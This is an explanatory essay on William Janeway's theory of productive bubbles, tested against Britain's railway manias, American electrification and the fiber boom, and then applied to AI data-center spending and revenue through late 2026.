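# William Janeway's theory of productive bubbles and the AI data-center boom

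## What Janeway means by a productive bubble

A financial bubble is a period in which investors bid the price of an asset far above what its likely earnings could justify, until the price collapses. William Janeway, an American venture capitalist and economist, thinks a few bubbles have paid for things that no careful investor would have funded, such as railways, power grids and the physical internet, although much of the economic literature treats bubbles as waste. By "productive bubble" he means a speculative boom that funds the large-scale building of a technology able to raise the whole economy's productivity, even if the investors lose their money. Since 2024, the idea has also been applied to artificial intelligence, because technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and people who suspect a bubble want to know what it would leave behind.

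Janeway earned a doctorate in economics at Cambridge and in 1988 joined the private-equity firm Warburg Pincus, where he built the technology investment team. The firm invested about $50 million in each of two software companies, VERITAS and BEA Systems, and made $750 million on one and $6.5 billion on the other, much of it by selling during the internet boom of the late 1990s. He later gave his fullest statement of the theory in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012, revised 2018).

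### Why careful investors do not build networks

Janeway starts from the fact that investors cannot know what a new network will be worth. He describes innovation as beginning with research and invention and ending with commercial experiments. In between, somebody has to build the network on which the experiments will run, at enormous cost. The network's value depends on businesses that nobody has thought of yet.

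Janeway follows the economist John Maynard Keynes in holding that for some questions, including the fate of a new invention, there are no odds to calculate. This is worse than ordinary risk, such as roulette, where a player does not know where the ball will land but can work out the odds. An investor who insists on a calculation will therefore avoid new inventions. In *William H. Janeway Says More…* (2023), a Project Syndicate interview, he said that investors who care only about efficiency end up in the least risky projects, the ones whose outcome they can credibly quantify at the start.

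The money has to come from funders who do not need that calculation. In *The Necessity of Bubbles*, Janeway (2022) finds two such sources in history: states pursuing national purposes such as defense or development, and financial speculators. Research has mostly depended on the state since the big corporations that once ran central laboratories lost the market positions that paid for them. Either source can fund networks. The US government built the interstate highways, while promoters and speculators built Britain's railways. Both built too much, with the US government running superhighways across empty country and the British promoters laying competing lines along the same routes.

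Speculators can ignore the return on the network because they plan to sell their shares at a higher price, and many do even when the project fails. Janeway (2012), in *Reasoning about Rationality*, takes the link between share prices and construction from Keynes, who argued that spending an extravagant sum on a new project makes sense if the promoter can float it on the stock exchange at an immediate profit.

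In a bubble, investors also stop worrying about whether a start-up will be able to raise more money later. In *Productive Bubbles*, a talk to software entrepreneurs, Janeway (2015) described a start-up that wants £5 million now but will need £25 million in total before it can support itself. An investor who likes the company may still refuse, because the first £5 million is lost if the other £20 million never arrives. Janeway cites two Harvard Business School researchers, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, who found that more of the start-ups founded during the internet boom failed completely, but that those that succeeded did so on a larger scale. The larger successes are the more important finding, since careless investing alone would explain the failures. His favorite example is Amazon, which raised $2.2 billion before its operations brought in more cash than they used. He thinks it would have gone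 bankrupt by the autumn of 2000 without the last $650 million.

### The three-player game and two kinds of waste

Janeway fits these pieces into what he calls a three-player game. The state is the political body with enough coercive power to set rules for everyone else, though business and financial interests keep trying to capture it. The market economy is the set of institutions through which people produce and exchange goods, and its virtues are regularity and predictability. In financial capitalism, people with ready money look for breaks in that regularity, such as a new trade route or technology, and profit by backing new competitors against established firms.

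When the game goes well, state-funded research gives speculators something to bet on, their money pays for the infrastructure, and firms in the market economy use it to raise living standards. But a crash can put sound employers out of business, and people who have grown rich can use the political process to protect their wealth.

This guesswork produces losses, which Janeway sorts into two kinds. Schumpeterian waste, named after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist known for the idea of "creative destruction", results from experimentation and includes dead-end research, useless inventions and failed companies. Janeway considers it unavoidable and thinks the ability to tolerate it is the chief virtue of a growing market economy. Keynesian waste is labor and equipment standing idle in a slump. It supports no experiments, and it gets worse with time because skills fade and machines rust. He complains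 that people who hold the state to strict standards of efficiency get both wrong, because they block the experiments and tolerate the unemployment.

### Focus and locus

Bubbles differ in how much of each kind of waste they cause, and Janeway distinguishes them by focus and locus. Focus is what investors are betting on, and in particular whether the asset could raise productivity if people deployed it at scale. Locus is where the betting takes place, whether mainly in shares or with borrowed money. The terms come from *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (Janeway, 2025), but he had made the same two distinctions in the 2015 talk.

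| | Locus: banks and other lenders, high leverage | Locus: mainly the stock market, low leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Focus: technology that could raise productivity across the economy** | (neither of his two main cases) | Internet boom, late 1990s |
| **Focus: assets without that potential** | Housing boom, 2004–07 | Cryptocurrencies, as he saw them in 2018 |

Investors in the internet boom paid for the network and for a first wave of experiments in using it. About $6 trillion of paper wealth then disappeared, central banks cut interest rates, and the economy carried on. The housing boom, by contrast, left unfinished houses and a banking crisis.

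Leverage, the use of borrowed money to pay for an investment, accounts for much of the difference in damage. Janeway gave the journalist Jessica Lessin figures that she published in *Bitcoins, Unicorns, and Why All Bubbles Aren't Created Equal* (2018). In the stock and bond markets, debt is at most about equal to the investors' own money, while banks in 2007 reported ratios of debt to capital of 30 to 1 and higher. At 30 to 1, a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its capital, whereas at 1 to 1 it takes a fall of 50 percent.

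The two main booms differed both in what people bought and in how they paid for it, so comparing them cannot by itself show that leverage made the second crash worse. To support that claim, Janeway relies on the economists Moritz Schularick and Alan M. Taylor, who showed that bubbles built on borrowing have repeatedly set off financial crises over the past century and a half.

Janeway has also changed which kinds of speculation he considers dangerous. In 2018 he put the danger in speculation that draws in deposit-taking banks, and he counted junk bonds, the tradable debt of risky companies, as safe alongside shares. In 2025 he separated equity markets from credit markets instead. A boom that companies financed mainly by selling bonds could therefore count as safe under the 2018 distinction but dangerous under the 2025 one.

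Focus is harder to judge in time, because nobody can know a network's value before it exists. Janeway says the object of the bubble must be a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and build on, as they did with steam power. This test rules out some bubbles but still leaves guesswork. In *Productive Bubbles*, an essay for the magazine *Noema* with the same title as his talk, Janeway concedes that the long-run benefit of an innovation is often unclear at first. A good focus also doesn't guarantee a useful legacy. London investors rushed into electric-lighting shares in the early 1880s and lost their money within a year or so. Janeway, following the historian David Kynaston, thinks the experience discouraged the City of London from financing new technology.

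### Why the builders lose their money

Even a network that everybody wants can ruin the company that builds it. The trouble lies in the gap between the cost of building and the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit once the equipment is in place. Take some invented numbers. A company spends $10 billion on a network and sells 10 billion units of service, each of which costs 10 cents to supply:

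average cost = ($10 billion + 10 billion × $0.10) ÷ 10 billion = $1.10 per unit

The company breaks even at a price of $1.10. But the construction money is already spent, so a company with spare capacity gains from any extra sale above 10 cents. If a rival owns a similar network, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls toward 10 cents. Revenue at that price is $1 billion, which only covers running costs, so the company loses the entire $10 billion it spent on construction. More customers would not reduce the loss, because selling 20 billion units at 10 cents would double both revenue and running costs.

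Janeway's standard example is electricity, where the marginal cost is close to zero. In the 2015 talk, he called the resulting contest "checkbook poker," in which companies that borrowed to build generating plants cannot service the debt and go bankrupt one after another, and whoever has the most money wins.

Bankruptcy wipes out the investors, but the network remains. Suppose a new owner buys the $10 billion network for $500 million. The owner needs only 5 cents a unit above running costs to recover the purchase price, so it can charge 15 cents where the builder needed $1.10. The investors' loss subsidizes later users, provided the equipment still works and is worth running when the new owner takes over.

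The surviving companies benefit from ending the price war, and customers who want a reliable service may need it to end too. In electricity, governments restricted competition by giving each utility a local monopoly, and the utility accepted limits on its prices and rate of return. In the example, a regulator would allow $1.10 plus a permitted profit. Janeway expects something similar wherever building costs far exceed marginal costs. The blog post *Ai, Britain’s 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* (2025) quotes him as writing that earlier technological revolutions often matured into a regulated monopoly or a stable oligopoly, meaning a few large firms that refrain from undercutting one another. Such an oligopoly keeps prices up as a cartel would, but he adds that it is difficult to maintain. Each firm has an incentive to undercut the others, since at a price of $1.10 it can quietly sell extra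 units at 90 cents and make 80 cents on each.

### The state's part, and the sign of a bubble

Janeway gives the state other jobs besides regulating utilities. In the *Noema* essay he points out that Parliament let British railway companies take land if they paid compensation, and limited their shareholders' losses to what they had invested. American governments gave railroads public land. After the Second World War the US Department of Defense paid for research in everything from silicon to software, then bought the early products, which let suppliers bring their costs down. By about 1980 private investors could take over. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Janeway has reminded fellow technology investors that they all relied on a platform the department developed.

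In *Productive Bubbles*, which *Noema* published on 27 July 2021, Janeway's candidate for the next productive bubble was green technology. Tesla had raised about $14 billion of risk capital, its share price had risen more than tenfold in three years, and a string of other electric-vehicle companies had followed it to market. But he found no state willing to act as a buyer. He argued that the loan guarantees in the 2009 US stimulus law were the wrong tool, and that start-ups needed purchase contracts that the government could renew and expand as they performed, like those the Pentagon gave semiconductor firms in the 1960s. He thought governments could not create a productive bubble on demand but could prepare good targets for one. The essay is not about AI and appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, although a finance blog recirculated it in December 2024.

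In the same essay, Janeway's sign of a bubble is that demand rises with the price. Buyers normally want less of something as its price rises, but in a bubble the rising price attracts them, and trading volume rises too. Janeway saw this from the selling side during the internet boom, when Warburg Pincus twice distributed $2 billion of freely tradable shares to its own investors. Despite the new supply, the price kept rising between the two distributions and after the second.

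Skeptical fund managers have trouble stopping such a rise because their clients may leave before the crash. Janeway's example is Julian Robertson, a hedge-fund manager who refused to buy internet shares. His investors kept withdrawing their money, and he closed his fund at the end of March 2000, within weeks of the market's peak.

Rising demand at rising prices marks a bubble in houses as well as in railways, so it does not distinguish bubbles by their focus, the kind of asset being speculated on. Janeway wants regulators to concentrate on borrowing and let lightly leveraged bubbles run their course, even apparently useless ones, because a government that suppressed speculation early might find no eager investors left when a productive bubble came along.

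### Perez, and Hobart and Huber

Janeway's account often appears beside those of Carlota Perez and the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* divides each technological revolution since 1771 into an installation phase and a deployment phase. Thompson's Stratechery article *The Benefits of Bubbles* summarizes her argument that speculators overbuild during installation, a crash ends that phase, and other people put the money-losing investments to use during deployment. Janeway borrows from Perez, and his 2012 lecture slides reproduce her table of five revolutions, but his account is looser than her recurring sequence. In his view, bubbles form wherever people trade assets, speculators only occasionally pick a technology that matters, and a crash does not guarantee that a deployment phase will follow.

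Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, partners at the investment firm Anomaly, view bubbles more favorably than Janeway does. In *Boom* (2024) they praise "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will differ sharply from the past, and contrast them with "mean-reversion" bubbles such as the one in subprime mortgages. This distinction is close to Janeway's focus test, but they differ from him on coordination. Janeway's early investor needs confidence that later investors will follow, whereas Hobart and Huber describe different industries making one another's bets safer at the same time. Internet providers and search engines made online shops a better idea, and the shops encouraged businesses funded by advertising, whose free content gave people more reason to go online. Thompson concludes from this that a bubble can leave behind know-how as well as equipment, which would matter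 a good deal if the equipment wore out quickly.

They also claim that a few massive successes more than make up for the collapses, according to *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis. Hobart told Thompson that the book is an exhortation and that he hopes some readers will quit their jobs halfway through and start something crazy. Janeway, who made his money by selling before the crash, only asks people to tolerate the waste.

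## What the railway, electricity and fiber booms left behind

Janeway's theory rests mainly on Britain's railway manias, American electrification in the 1920s and the laying of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. In each case the equipment outlasted the crash. The booms differ in how much investors lost and how long everyone else waited to benefit.

### Britain's railways

Janeway counts the British railway manias of the 1830s and 1840s as productive bubbles. But the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko points out in *This time is different* (2010) that investors in the first mania made money. Parliament authorized about 1,700 miles of line between 1835 and 1837, and share prices then collapsed. Construction continued for years anyway, partly because shareholders had no easy way out. A buyer put down perhaps £2 on a £50 share and owed the rest in installments, known as calls, as the work went on.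 To escape the calls, some shareholders even paid other people to take their shares.

Investors who held on to their railway shares did well. Someone who owned one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway and bought a proportional part of every later share issue had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and held shares worth £172. Most lines were less profitable, but dividends across 52 established railways rose from 4.3 percent of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3 percent in mid-1847, when government bonds paid about 3 percent. Roughly three-quarters of the railways' funding was equity and the rest was debt. By 1843 Britain had just over 2,000 miles of railway, ten times as much as in 1833, and the lines connected nearly all its major cities.

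Odlyzko says the episode was not a bubble in the economist's sense, since profits eventually justified the prices. It also isn't a case of investors' losses subsidizing later users. It does support Janeway's point about uncertainty, because the promoters extrapolated from a couple of successful lines and many of their critics had reasonable arguments.

The success of these railways encouraged a much larger mania in the 1840s, which ruined many investors. The following figures come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

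| Year | Miles authorized | Miles in service | Railway investment (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 1,918 |

The lines authorized in 1844–48, together with the 2,000 miles already open, would have given Britain almost 12,000 miles of railway. About 60 percent of that network existed by 1852. Investment peaked in 1847 at 7.3 percent of GDP, and nearly all of it came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë's shares, issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

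Odlyzko's index of railway share prices fell 64 percent between July 1845 and October 1849. Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* puts the average fall at 85 percent by January 1850. Odlyzko's index covers only a small number of established lines, which may explain the difference.

The new lines had little room for error. Official forecasts promised a profit of only about 7 percent on capital. Construction then cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue came in 30 to 40 percent too low, and running costs took half of the revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. For every £100 of planned capital, a 7 percent profit required revenue of £11.67, of which £7 would remain after running costs. If revenue was 35 percent lower, half of it went on running costs and the capital came to £150, the return was:

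£11.67 × 0.65 × 0.5 ÷ £150 = 2.5 percent

This is less than government bonds had paid in 1844, and many shareholders had hoped for far more than the official 7 percent. Odlyzko calculates that their plans implied total railway revenue of about £60 million by the early 1850s, but actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

Odlyzko says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that "hardly any of the lines that were built" in Britain's railway mania "were left unused", because revenue covered the running expenses. This is compatible with Janeway's emphasis on competing routes, since two lines may both carry trains where one would have been enough. In the United States, Janeway wrote in *The Spectator*, companies laid some 80,000 miles of track in the 1880s and about 40,000 miles went into bankruptcy in the four years to 1897, though a bankrupt company's track can still carry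 trains.

The railways may have benefited the wider economy quickly. Britain entered a long period of growth around 1850, just after railway shares hit bottom, and many people partly credited the railways, although Odlyzko doubts anyone can settle how much credit they deserve. Revenue per mile passed its 1845 level in 1856, when the network was more than three times as long as it had been in 1845. Investors were also right about how large the industry would become. Britain's network eventually reached about 24,000 miles, within the range enthusiasts had forecast for 1851, but not until the early 1920s.

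### American electricity

According to Janeway, US generating capacity rose from 13 to 33 million kilowatts during the bull market of the 1920s. Public utility holding companies raised much of the money and supplied technical expertise. The economist Randall Morck observes in *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021) that the crash of 1929 destroyed the wealth of people who had invested in power grids, but the grids remained.

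Factories needed more than the utilities' capacity to become more productive. Their owners also had to replace the shafts and belts driven by a central steam engine with separate electric motors. This change was under way before the boom and continued after the crash, so the speculation of the late 1920s does not account for the whole gain in productivity. Part of the gain came in the 1930s, after many of the original investors had lost their money.

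Janeway quotes Keynes's 1931 claim that the world's wealth grew as much in the five years before the crash, from 1925 to 1929, as in any other ten or twenty. But Keynes was counting buildings, roads, cars and better ways of producing metals and food as well as electricity. The electricity boom is good evidence that a network can survive its investors' losses, but Keynes's broad count makes it weaker evidence of how much a boom speeds up the benefits.

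### Fiber

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent over $100 billion on fiber-optic networks across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*. They believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing at least tenfold a year. Odlyzko, then a researcher at Bell Labs, found that it was only doubling each year. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 1,000, while annual doubling multiplies it by eight.

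Level 3, one of the new fiber companies, was spending about $110 million a week on its network. Its shares later fell 95 percent, and Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks went bankrupt. For over a decade, much of the cable remained dark fiber, meaning it was in the ground but carried no traffic. In the early 2010s, video streaming and other new uses absorbed much of the surplus.

This delay affects how people judge the boom. In June 2010, Odlyzko described the roughly $100 billion spent on long-haul fiber as "wasteful and wasted". The Reuters column, written fifteen years later, credits the same cables with providing the bandwidth for Netflix and YouTube. Users in the 2010s did benefit, but the builders had laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time. A slower program could have served the same users with less money tied up in unused fiber.

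The fiber boom also fits poorly with Janeway's description of the internet bubble as one with little leverage. Divergent Compute's newsletter article *Dark Fiber, Again* says that American carriers invested more than $500 billion between 1996 and 2001, "most of it borrowed". The total is larger than the $100 billion for fiber because it includes switches and wireless equipment. A newsletter is weak support for so large a claim, but other accounts also suggest substantial borrowing. Level 3's co-founder Kevin O'Hara recalled that banks as well as stock investors were throwing money at the company, and Transformer reports serious losses among lenders.

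Janeway's description fits the dot-com start-ups better. They raised their money mainly by selling shares, but as Odlyzko says, they made few physical investments beyond some warehouses. The carriers, which built the network, borrowed heavily to do it. So the internet boom is poor evidence that speculators can pay for infrastructure mainly with equity. The British railways of the 1830s are a better example.

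The telecom failures still did not cause a banking collapse like the one in 2008. That suggests heavy borrowing by the builders is less dangerous than heavy borrowing by banks, a view closer to Janeway's position in 2018 than to his 2025 distinction between equity and credit. But the government also did a great deal to soften the recession. According to the Reuters column, the Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates to 1 percent, and the swing from budget surplus to deficit provided a stimulus worth 5.5 percent of GDP.

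### Whether a plan would have worked better

Even if the railways were worth having, a mania may have been a bad way to get them. In the railway chapter of *Boom and Bust*, William Quinn and John D. Turner call the 1840s mania "much too wasteful to be considered useful". Quinn told the economics columnist Tim Harford, in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), that the mania left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe had used central planning. Harford asks why anyone should expect good investments from people who are afraid of missing out or hope to sell to a greater fool.

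The historian Mark Casson estimated the waste by designing an alternative to the British rail network of 1914. His network would have given equivalent service with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000 and cost about 25 percent less to build, a saving equal to about 15 percent of a year's GDP. Casson thinks Britain could have avoided most of the waste if the government had kept and strengthened the planning role it briefly gave a department of the Board of Trade in 1844–45.

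The best reply comes from Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*. He accepts Casson's estimate but doubts that planners in the 1840s would have done better, because they shared the investors' mistakes. Short local journeys turned out to be the railways' main source of income, but almost everyone had expected the money to come from connecting the big cities, and thought the straightest line was best even if it bypassed the towns along the way. Sir Robert Peel, who was prime minister when Parliament made the crucial decisions, strongly supported direct lines and compared one of them to a Roman road. At a meeting of railway experts in 1852, the engineer John Hawkshaw said that a government would have laid down "rigid unbending straight lines", and nobody there contradicted him.

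This defense of the mania is persuasive but narrow. Odlyzko limits his conclusion to Britain in the 1840s and says it does not show that industrial policy is always inadvisable. The argument depends on nobody yet knowing how people would use the new technology. Countries that built railways later could learn from Britain's mistakes, and so could British governments later in the century, when Odlyzko agrees that more intervention would have helped. He also told Harford that a third railway mania, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors and that its social gains may not have outweighed their losses.

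### The cost of the crashes

The Reuters Breakingviews column from October 2025 goes further and denies that any bubble is good. It accepts that booms speed up new technologies, but argues that in *Boom*, Hobart and Huber ignore how severe the busts were. Britain's canal mania led to a commercial crisis in 1793. American companies laid some 30,000 miles of railroad between 1865 and 1873, and then the failure of Jay Cooke & Company, a bank deeply involved in railroad finance, set off a panic and a depression that lasted for the rest of the decade. The column also blames the internet bubble for part of the 2008 crisis, because the low interest rates that softened the dot-com crash helped to inflate house prices.

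Janeway would agree about 1873, since he too thinks speculation becomes dangerous when it reaches the banks. The link from the internet bubble to 2008 is less convincing, because the housing crash also took years of reckless mortgage lending. The British mania of the 1840s is harder to classify. According to the column, it contributed to the banking crisis of 1847, but Quinn thinks the damage was limited because banks had stayed away from the bubble. Odlyzko describes a panic that threatened the whole financial system until the government told the Bank of England to break the law and supply cash. But he also takes seriously the argument that railway spending kept Britain out of the depression that hit continental Europe in 1846–47.

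The strongest case for accepting such crashes is that innovators keep very little of the value they create. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American companies captured 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers. Morck defends manias with similar findings that corporate research earns the company perhaps 10 to 15 percent a year, but earns the economy as a whole well over 40 percent. Companies consider only their own return, so they do too little research. A mania might make up the shortfall by providing more money for a new technology than any government program could.

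This explains how a boom can ruin its investors and still leave society better off, but it does not show that any particular boom did. The estimates are for innovation in general, and the return on a new idea is a poor guide to the return on a third railroad between New York and Chicago. Morck presents the benefit of manias as a hypothesis. Testing it for a given boom would require weighing the gains to users against the unemployment and business failures that followed the crash, and the answer could differ between the crashes of 1847 and 1873.

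### Booms that people have forgotten

Railways, electricity and the internet are famous partly because they worked. A theory tested only on them will look better than it should, because the sample leaves out booms in technologies that failed. Even the railway mania of the 1830s included failures that are now forgotten. Harford recounts that promoters were pushing sail-powered trains and rocket locomotives that were supposed to travel at several hundred miles an hour.

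William Gildea, an investment writer, studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle makers in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

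An investor who knows only that a boom involves heavy construction can use this as a base rate and expect a bust about three times out of four. The 58 percent loss applies only to the busts, so it is not the expected loss across all 200 booms. Half of the busts for which it was calculated had losses at least that large.

The base rate is consistent with Janeway's claim that speculators only occasionally pick a technology that matters. It also makes his examples less reassuring during a new boom, which may not turn out like the railways.

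But Gildea's figures cover busts and share prices, not whether the equipment proved useful. British railway shares fell 64 percent in the 1840s, not far from his median though over a longer period, and the country got a national network. Shares in a useless technology could have fallen just as far. To test Janeway's theory on this sample, a researcher would need to know how much of each boom's equipment was still in use ten or twenty years later, who benefited from it, and what the same money could have built without a mania.

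## How the theory has been applied to AI spending

Writers who apply Janeway's theory to AI have to judge the boom while companies are still building data centers. Janeway did so in two 2025 essays for Project Syndicate and was doubtful in both.

### Janeway's 2025 essays

Janeway's first essay came out on 29 August 2025, and Arab News reprinted it as *What will remain after the AI and crypto bubbles?* He thought AI and cryptocurrencies were both in bubbles because, in both markets, rising prices were attracting buyers, new suppliers were rushing in, and amateurs were investing. But a cryptocurrency pays its owner nothing, so its price depends on what the next buyer will pay. He thought support from the Trump administration could continue to attract buyers. AI investors, by contrast, eventually need the data centers to earn back their cost.

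Janeway argued that AI share prices would last only if customers spent enough on AI to justify the investment and competing suppliers could all make money at once. He was particularly concerned about the second condition, because a price war like those that ruined earlier network builders could also ruin AI companies, however popular their products became.

In Janeway's account, chips, data centers and power supply, which the analyst Nicolas Colin calls the "compute-energy stack", take the place of railway tracks and power grids. Janeway wrote that no boom of this kind had ever rewarded its investors steadily, without a serious disruption. He worried even more about the state's part in the three-player game than about the bubbles, because the Trump administration was cutting money for research agencies and attacking universities. That might leave later speculators with fewer technologies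 to bet on.

Janeway also wondered whether the AI bubble had already peaked with OpenAI's disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August, but it had not. By October, technology leaders were admitting there was a bubble but saying it would leave everyone better off, according to the Reuters column that disputes the idea of a good bubble.

In his second essay, *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (November 2025), Janeway asked what businesses were getting from AI. One careful study found that AI assistance made customer-service workers 15 percent more productive, with gains of more than 30 percent for the least experienced. But a survey by MIT's Project NANDA, which Janeway acknowledged was less rigorous, found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. Its researchers blamed a "learning gap" between the few companies that got expert help and those that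 tried to build their own systems, and companies can close such a gap with practice.

He thought the technology itself was a more lasting problem. A language model produces text by predicting which token, a word or piece of a word, will probably come next, so it will sometimes be wrong. Somebody has to check its output wherever mistakes are expensive. For example, a junior programmer with an AI tool can write code very quickly, but the time senior engineers spend reviewing it may cancel the gain.

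Consumers were not paying much either. ChatGPT reportedly had 800 million weekly users, of whom only about 11 million paid. Google and Apple were putting AI assistants in their free browsers, so OpenAI might have to compete for advertising in an already mature market.

Janeway feared that if several models performed about equally well, business customers would treat AI as a commodity and buy from whoever charged least. Some might not need the big models at all. He suggested that an institution such as JPMorgan could train small models on its own carefully chosen data, and that these models would make fewer mistakes and need less checking. He expected the bubble to end when investors realized that the industry was breaking up into specialized providers.

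The largest technology companies had mostly funded their AI spending with their own cash. Oracle, which had less cash, had arranged about $38 billion of debt. OpenAI planned to invest at least $1 trillion over five years, which Janeway thought would require large-scale borrowing. He also pointed to circular financing, in which chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers fund one another's purchases. A chipmaker might invest in a developer that then spends the money on its chips, so the chipmaker's sales rise without new money from customers.

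He concluded that an early bust might do some good, because it could keep many planned data centers from becoming stranded assets and prevent a wave of risky borrowing. He wrote that a truly productive bubble would most likely come only years after the present one had cooled.

This conclusion seems to conflict with the rest of his theory, in which later users benefit from the excess capacity that a bubble leaves behind. There are two possible explanations. Because of the borrowing, a crash could cost more than the extra data centers are worth. The data centers may also have little value to later users, depending on how long the equipment stays useful.

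Janeway expected a long wait because earlier technologies had needed one. Construction of the first American railroad began in 1828, but Montgomery Ward, the mail-order retailer he treats as the railroads' "killer app", opened in 1872. Edison's power station started up in 1882, but factories didn't see the main gains until the 1930s. The Model T came 32 years after the internal combustion engine. The length of these delays depends heavily on which application is counted. American railroads carried passengers and freight for decades before Montgomery Ward opened, so 44 years overstates how long the public waited for a benefit.

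### Naughton and DeLong

John Naughton, a technology columnist for the Observer, has followed Janeway's work for years. On his blog on 17 November 2025, he recommended the new essay and wrote that he had first learned from Janeway's *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* how central speculative bubbles are to technological development (Naughton, 2025). He was expecting a crash in 2026 and found it "oddly reassuring" that Janeway did not know where AI belonged among past bubbles or how soon it would raise productivity.

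In an Observer column in April 2024, Naughton mapped AI onto five stages of a bubble, from the arrival of a new technology to the final panic, without mentioning Janeway. He had used Janeway's work to examine AI in a Guardian piece the previous December, according to a blog post by Shabutdinov (2024). A model of stages can help estimate how close a crash is, but it applies equally to tulips and railways, so it can't be used to judge whether a bubble will leave something useful behind, which is the question Janeway's theory addresses.

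The economist Brad DeLong replied to Janeway's second essay the day it appeared. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (2025), he called the essay the best attempt he had seen that fall but "greatly oversimplified". He counted at least twelve forces at work in the AI boom and thought only about six were familiar from earlier productive bubbles.

The familiar features of a bubble include con artists, enthusiasts who build too much, and the risk of a financial crisis. Some of the overbuilding is useful to society even though it loses money. Excitement also persuades companies to make investments that depend on one another, which is close to Hobart and Huber's argument about coordination. A few businesses are sound without any bubble. DeLong thought the proven businesses in AI were small specialized models, such as programming assistants, and tools for entertainment.

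One of the new forces is defensive spending. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta already earn enormous profits, and DeLong says they believe a company with an inferior AI model will lose out to start-ups or to one of the others. A company that fears this may sensibly build AI that loses money. For example, a company might earn $100 billion a year from an existing business and see a 30 percent chance of losing all of it if its AI falls behind. It could reasonably spend up to $30 billion a year to remove that risk, even if the AI never earned anything.

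Defensive investors matter for Janeway's theory because they are neither states nor speculators. Speculators may stop paying for construction when the market turns, but a company protecting its search or software profits can keep building as long as those profits last and the threat seems real. Janeway's August essay had noted that the big platforms were paying for most of AI's physical assets, but it did not explore how their motive would affect the course of the boom.

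DeLong expects defensive spending to enlarge the build-out and make it harder for anyone to earn much from large models. He expects users to benefit most. He compares the ability to question a database in ordinary language with literacy, and thinks competition will keep it cheap. But he worries that companies will use friendly assistants to capture people's attention and sell them things, which could offset some of the gain in convenience. His other new forces include investors who expect AI to bring about paradise or catastrophe, and changes in how people think. He says the combination leaves him "largely at sea".

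### Focus: what AI was earning by late 2026

Some of Janeway's evidence about focus went out of date within a year. He had cited OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. The company reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

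The models have also improved. By December 2026 the strongest often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The economist Raghuram Rajan doubts that the market's euphoria is justified but accepts that AI outperforms people at many tasks. In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Rajan (2026) says AI can write referee reports on his research papers that rival those of human referees. People still have to check important work, but a model that can find mistakes in a proof can do some of the checking that Janeway expected to cancel the gains.

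The 95 percent figure counted failed pilots, so none of this directly updates it. Most pilots could still fail while a minority of customers spend heavily. But the revenue shows that customers were already paying large sums to use AI during the boom. Janeway had expected this to take decades, based on his historical examples.

His first condition was that customers spend enough to justify the investment. Warren and Gildea, writing for the newsletter Exponential View at the end of November 2026, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They contrast this with past busts, when companies built before they had paying customers. To cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years as well, revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year:

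1.64 × 1.64 = 2.69

The estimate implies that revenue must reach about 2.7 times its present level. Revenue is now 1.43 times the yearly cost, so the estimate also implies that this cost will become almost four times as large (1.43 × 2.69 = 3.85). Companies could still lower the target by cutting chip orders that suppliers have not delivered.

Growth of 64 percent a year is about 13 percent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter, well above that pace but down from about 144 percent in the quarter before. OpenAI's annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

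The 143 percent figure also depends on how many years a data center's chips will be worth running, because a shorter life would raise the yearly cost. If the revenue includes what AI developers pay to rent computers, some of it comes from the developers' investors rather than from people using AI.

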